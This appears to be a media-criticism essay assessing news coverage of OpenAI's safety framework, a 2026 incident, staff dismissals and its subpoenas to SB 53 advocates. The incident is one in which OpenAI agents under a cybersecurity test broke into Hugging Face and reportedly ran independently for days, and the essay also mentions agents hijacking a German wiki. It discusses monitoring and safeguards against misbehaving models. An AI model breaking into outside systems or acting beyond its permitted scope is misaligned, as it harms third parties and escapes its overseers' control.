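In an earlier article, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (7 March), Beatrice Nolan (2025) covered a complaint by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. In 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages. In a new blog post, the company linked that caution to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions, wrote on X that "none of it" rested on that belief. He feared that OpenAI was preparing to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

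The story relied on Brundage's posts and OpenAI's text. Nolan added interviews, including one with Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who thought OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than the old ones. OpenAI did not respond, and Brundage declined to say more. The staged release supports Brundage's account of what OpenAI did, but Nolan quoted no one else who had been there about what its staff believed at the time. Two errors in her article were still uncorrected in early 2026. It calls GPT-1 the "successor" of GPT-2, and it describes GPT-2 as "particularly good" at tasks such as coding when the context requires the opposite.

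*OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025), published on 19 June, had less original material. It combined an OpenAI blog post with an Axios interview in which Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors to the company's o3 model to reach the "high" level for biological weapons. OpenAI did not immediately answer Nolan's request for comment, which she made outside working hours.

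The summary at the top of her article exaggerated an already serious warning in two ways. It described "high" as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", although "critical" is higher. It also said that the models might enable people with "no scientific background" to create dangerous agents, but the framework's threshold refers to novices with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

A day later Nolan covered the OpenAI Files, a long collection of concerns about the company's leadership, governance and safety culture. Two watchdog groups, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, had compiled it. The Midas Project later received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. In *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) wrote that much of the material had already appeared in the media. The sources included lawsuits, open letters and social media posts. The most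 damaging quotations in her article, in which former executives doubted Altman's fitness to lead the company, came from the journalist Karen Hao's work. OpenAI did not respond. The collection was useful as an index to older reporting, but it did not independently confirm that reporting, and the word "new" in Fortune's headline could easily mislead readers.

Fortune also covered harm to individual users in the November agency story about the 17-year-old and in Nolan's piece on safety tools. The Preparedness Framework does not cover the kind of harm at issue in lawsuits over users' deaths, because its definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it handled lesser harms through other safety measures and was studying how its models affect emotional well-being. The allegations in these lawsuits do not establish what caused the deaths, but the cases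 involve the danger to individuals, including children, that Radsch had raised in April. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra applied age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor did.

### The framework under strain in 2026

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has promised to change it. Two events in the summer of 2026 put pressure on the company to do so. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

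On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also described a two-week pause in some training. The company now required automated monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in training or testing. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), published on the technology site The Next Web.

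In the 2025 framework, OpenAI already required safeguards against misbehaving models during large-scale internal use, once the models reached the "high" level for cybersecurity. Neither Fortune nor Axios mentioned this rule. Both focused on what OpenAI would release to the public, but the failure at Hugging Face happened before release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, and the model came out two days later. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not published an update by then. It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI set out the new requirements in blog posts, which makes it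 difficult to tell when it considered them complete.

According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

### The preparedness team and the dismissed researchers

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the Financial Times report, and acknowledged that The Next Web should have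 sought comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams were responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team. The question would have mattered more under the first framework, which gave a dedicated team the job of running the tests and sending monthly reports to OpenAI's leaders and board. The 2025 version does not mention the team, so breaking it up would not have violated the company's published rules. Neither Goldman and Kahn nor Axios had noticed this change.

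Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Greg Casar, a member of Congress, suggested that OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, was more cautious. Her newsletter of 5 October drew on the Wall Street Journal, a Bloomberg report and public posts, and OpenAI did not answer her questions. She noted that the public did not know exactly what the researchers had shared or with whom. Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, and Nolan saw no clear link to the company's recent security incidents. She quoted Charlie Bullock of the legal research group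 LawAI, who said that California protects employees who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. Nolan concluded that the three researchers probably would not qualify for legal protection.

She also explained why the dismissals were awkward for OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had given two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. In its online summary of the article, Fortune claims that AI companies "alone decide" what the public learns about their safety incidents, which goes further than Nolan's evidence. She mentions that independent researchers revealed a case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, which the company had reportedly known about for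 months.

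## The subpoenas to Encode and other critics

On 10 October 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI completed its recapitalization, Fortune published *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), a story about OpenAI's legal demands on its critics. The story reported that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, had accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate supporters of SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

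OpenAI's lawyers had sent the subpoenas two months earlier, in August, while SB 53 was still a bill. The San Francisco Standard reported on them in September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of that month, and Calvin then gave his own account on X.

### How Musk's lawsuit reached outsiders

In an American civil case, each side can subpoena documents from people outside the lawsuit if the documents are relevant to a claim or defence. A lawyer can issue the subpoena without a judge's approval. If the recipient objects in writing, the side that issued it must ask the court to enforce it.

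OpenAI based the subpoenas on its own case against Musk, in which it had filed harassment claims on 9 April (OpenAI, 2025). In the introduction to that filing, OpenAI does not accuse Musk of secretly paying nonprofits, but if he had paid groups to oppose the restructuring, OpenAI could have argued that the payments were part of the harassment.

OpenAI had some reason to think Musk was looking for allies. In August 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) covered a court filing about Musk's approach to Meta's chief executive. Fortune (2026) later quoted the messages, in which Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it but did not join the bid, according to NDTV. Musk's approach explains why OpenAI's lawyers asked about Meta, but is not evidence that either man was funding Encode.

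Some of OpenAI's other suspicions were much weaker. It suspected that one subpoenaed group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, was linked to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house told the Standard that their street used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarised that report, including OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary's complaint that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

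### What OpenAI asked for

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Calvin's case involved two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted all nine requests from one of them on X. The newsletter writer thezvi, a harsh critic of the company, transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. The wording distinguishes "You" from "ENCODE", so this subpoena was probably the one addressed to Calvin.

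Five of the requests concerned possible links with Musk. Two of those five also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. The remaining four had no such limit, and OpenAI asked for:

- records identifying everyone who had given Encode money, with dates and amounts;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI;
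- all documents and communications about Musk's February 2025 offer or any other bid for OpenAI.

The request about SB 53 mentioned Musk only after the word "including", so it covered Calvin's messages about the bill even if they had nothing to do with Musk. These included his private exchanges with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, also received two subpoenas, one for himself and one for his organisation. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August. Johnston was in California at the time. His roommate texted him about the visit, and he received the documents by email. OpenAI asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's structure, but did not ask about SB 53.

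Johnston wrote on X that the subpoena amounted, "practically speaking", to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring, because the documents would have revealed those contacts. Goldman kept his qualification, but The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* dropped it and reported that OpenAI had demanded all those communications.

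Field counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō. Goldman's story named only Encode and the Midas Project.

### What Goldman added to the posts on X

Much of Goldman's article came from public posts, and she credited the Standard with the original report. In September the demands had seemed to concern only Musk and Meta, so the request about SB 53 was the main news in Calvin's thread.

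Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great". He was writing in a personal capacity and acknowledged the possible risk to his career. He thought Musk was "certainly out to get us", but warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who left the board after the failed attempt to remove Altman, praised some of OpenAI's work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Achiam's criticism carries weight because he had more to lose by speaking out, but he did not claim to know why the company had chosen these targets.

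Goldman also interviewed Calvin, who said he had waited to speak because he did not want the negotiations over SB 53 to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". He decided to speak after Newsom signed the bill, partly because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" it. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". Encode had only three full-time employees, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was still in college.

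Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused to hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had not replied. Calvin's thread and Kwon's post add that Encode's lawyers said some of the documents did not exist and objected to providing others. The objection matters more, because Encode presumably had plenty of messages about SB 53.

Goldman mentioned that Kwon had posted the requests but did not describe their contents, which would have shown readers that OpenAI's own evidence confirmed Calvin's central factual claim. She also left out Calvin's point that a judge had criticised OpenAI's approach to gathering evidence.

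### The exemption OpenAI wanted

Calvin also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken SB 53. On 11 August, around the time he received his subpoena, OpenAI wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

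OpenAI would have qualified easily, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test its models. Lehane argued that the change would avoid duplication, and that federal testers had security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacked. He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear.

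The duplication argument is reasonable for the EU code, which Lehane described as similar to the rules California was considering. It is much weaker for the federal route. Lehane did not specify what an agreement would have to contain, and letting a federal agency test a model does not replace publishing a safety framework or telling California about a dangerous incident. With such an agreement, a company could have met its obligations under the state law without doing either.

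Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. In his letter, Lehane never named the bill or asked Newsom to reject it, so Kwon's statement is literally defensible. But the exemption would have removed most of the law's force for OpenAI, so Calvin was right that it would have weakened the bill. California did not adopt the blanket exemption, but Lehane still welcomed the final version for setting out a "clearer path" to harmonising state and federal standards.

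### Kwon's defence

OpenAI referred Goldman to Kwon's post instead of giving her a separate statement. Kwon argued that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief in support of Musk, and that its funding "has not been fully disclosed". He said it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather information and wrote that Encode could simply say so if it had nothing relevant.

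Encode had indeed filed a brief in Musk's case, but its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only the part of his request that would stop the restructuring. Encode also declared that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, thought this answered the question about funding. It answers only part of the question, because the declaration covers the cost of one brief and not Encode's other income.

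Page was more persuasive about the subpoenas themselves. He wrote that nonprofits often file such briefs and that subpoenaing them for it is "HIGHLY unusual," since filing a brief does not make a group a party to the case. He was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups on the April open letter. But James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who spoke to Field, also found it "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He called it "really oppressive" to use the tactics of large corporate lawsuits on nonprofits.

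Kwon's first explanation did not cover the Midas Project, Ekō or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to Page, none of the three had filed a brief in the case, though Tyler Whitmer of the last group had signed Encode's as its lawyer. In a second post, Kwon said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports Johnston's reply that his group was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk. That puts its founding in about March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued OpenAI in a state court. Kwon was roughly right about the timing, but that does not show who funded the group.

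The San Francisco Foundation's experience also counts against Kwon's claim that OpenAI only wanted to learn about funding. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI subpoenaed the foundation anyway and asked for everything it had on OpenAI's structure.

On the SB 53 request, Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. This may explain why the request was so broad, but not why the bill was on the list. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which he did not think was necessarily better. The requests show that OpenAI asked for far more than it needed to identify Musk's money, but not that its leaders meant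 to intimidate anyone, and Calvin offered no direct evidence that they did.

### The judge's concern and the cost to the recipients

The court was already worried about how much OpenAI was demanding. Field reported that in August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, having seen "the scope of the discovery" that the company was trying to "drive through this opening". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence. On 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery on the bid, and on any part Meta had played in it, would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

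That ruling only indirectly supports the nonprofits' complaint that the subpoenas were too broad, because it concerned the bid and Meta, not whether Encode had to hand over its messages about SB 53. OpenAI did not pursue that question. Calvin wrote that the company never replied to Encode's objections, and Kwon's summary was "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Kwon did not apologise for the subpoenas and complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

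Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI asked for, but when he tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, adding that this was another way of constraining speech.

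### Fortune's later reporting on SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Johnston's group, The Midas Project, soon accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The law requires companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misbehaving models that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level.

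OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The ambiguity makes a deliberate violation harder to prove, but OpenAI could have clarified the rule beforehand instead of explaining its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

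Fortune revised the article the same day, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Nolan returned to the argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, Johnston pointed out that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. This fairly challenged OpenAI's handling of its newer models, but it did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February. Both of Nolan's articles quoted Calvin and Johnston without mentioning that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, which readers needed to know to weigh their criticism.

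In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the Hugging Face break-in had not triggered any disclosure rule. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. The article also quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but thought the new rules might be necessary.
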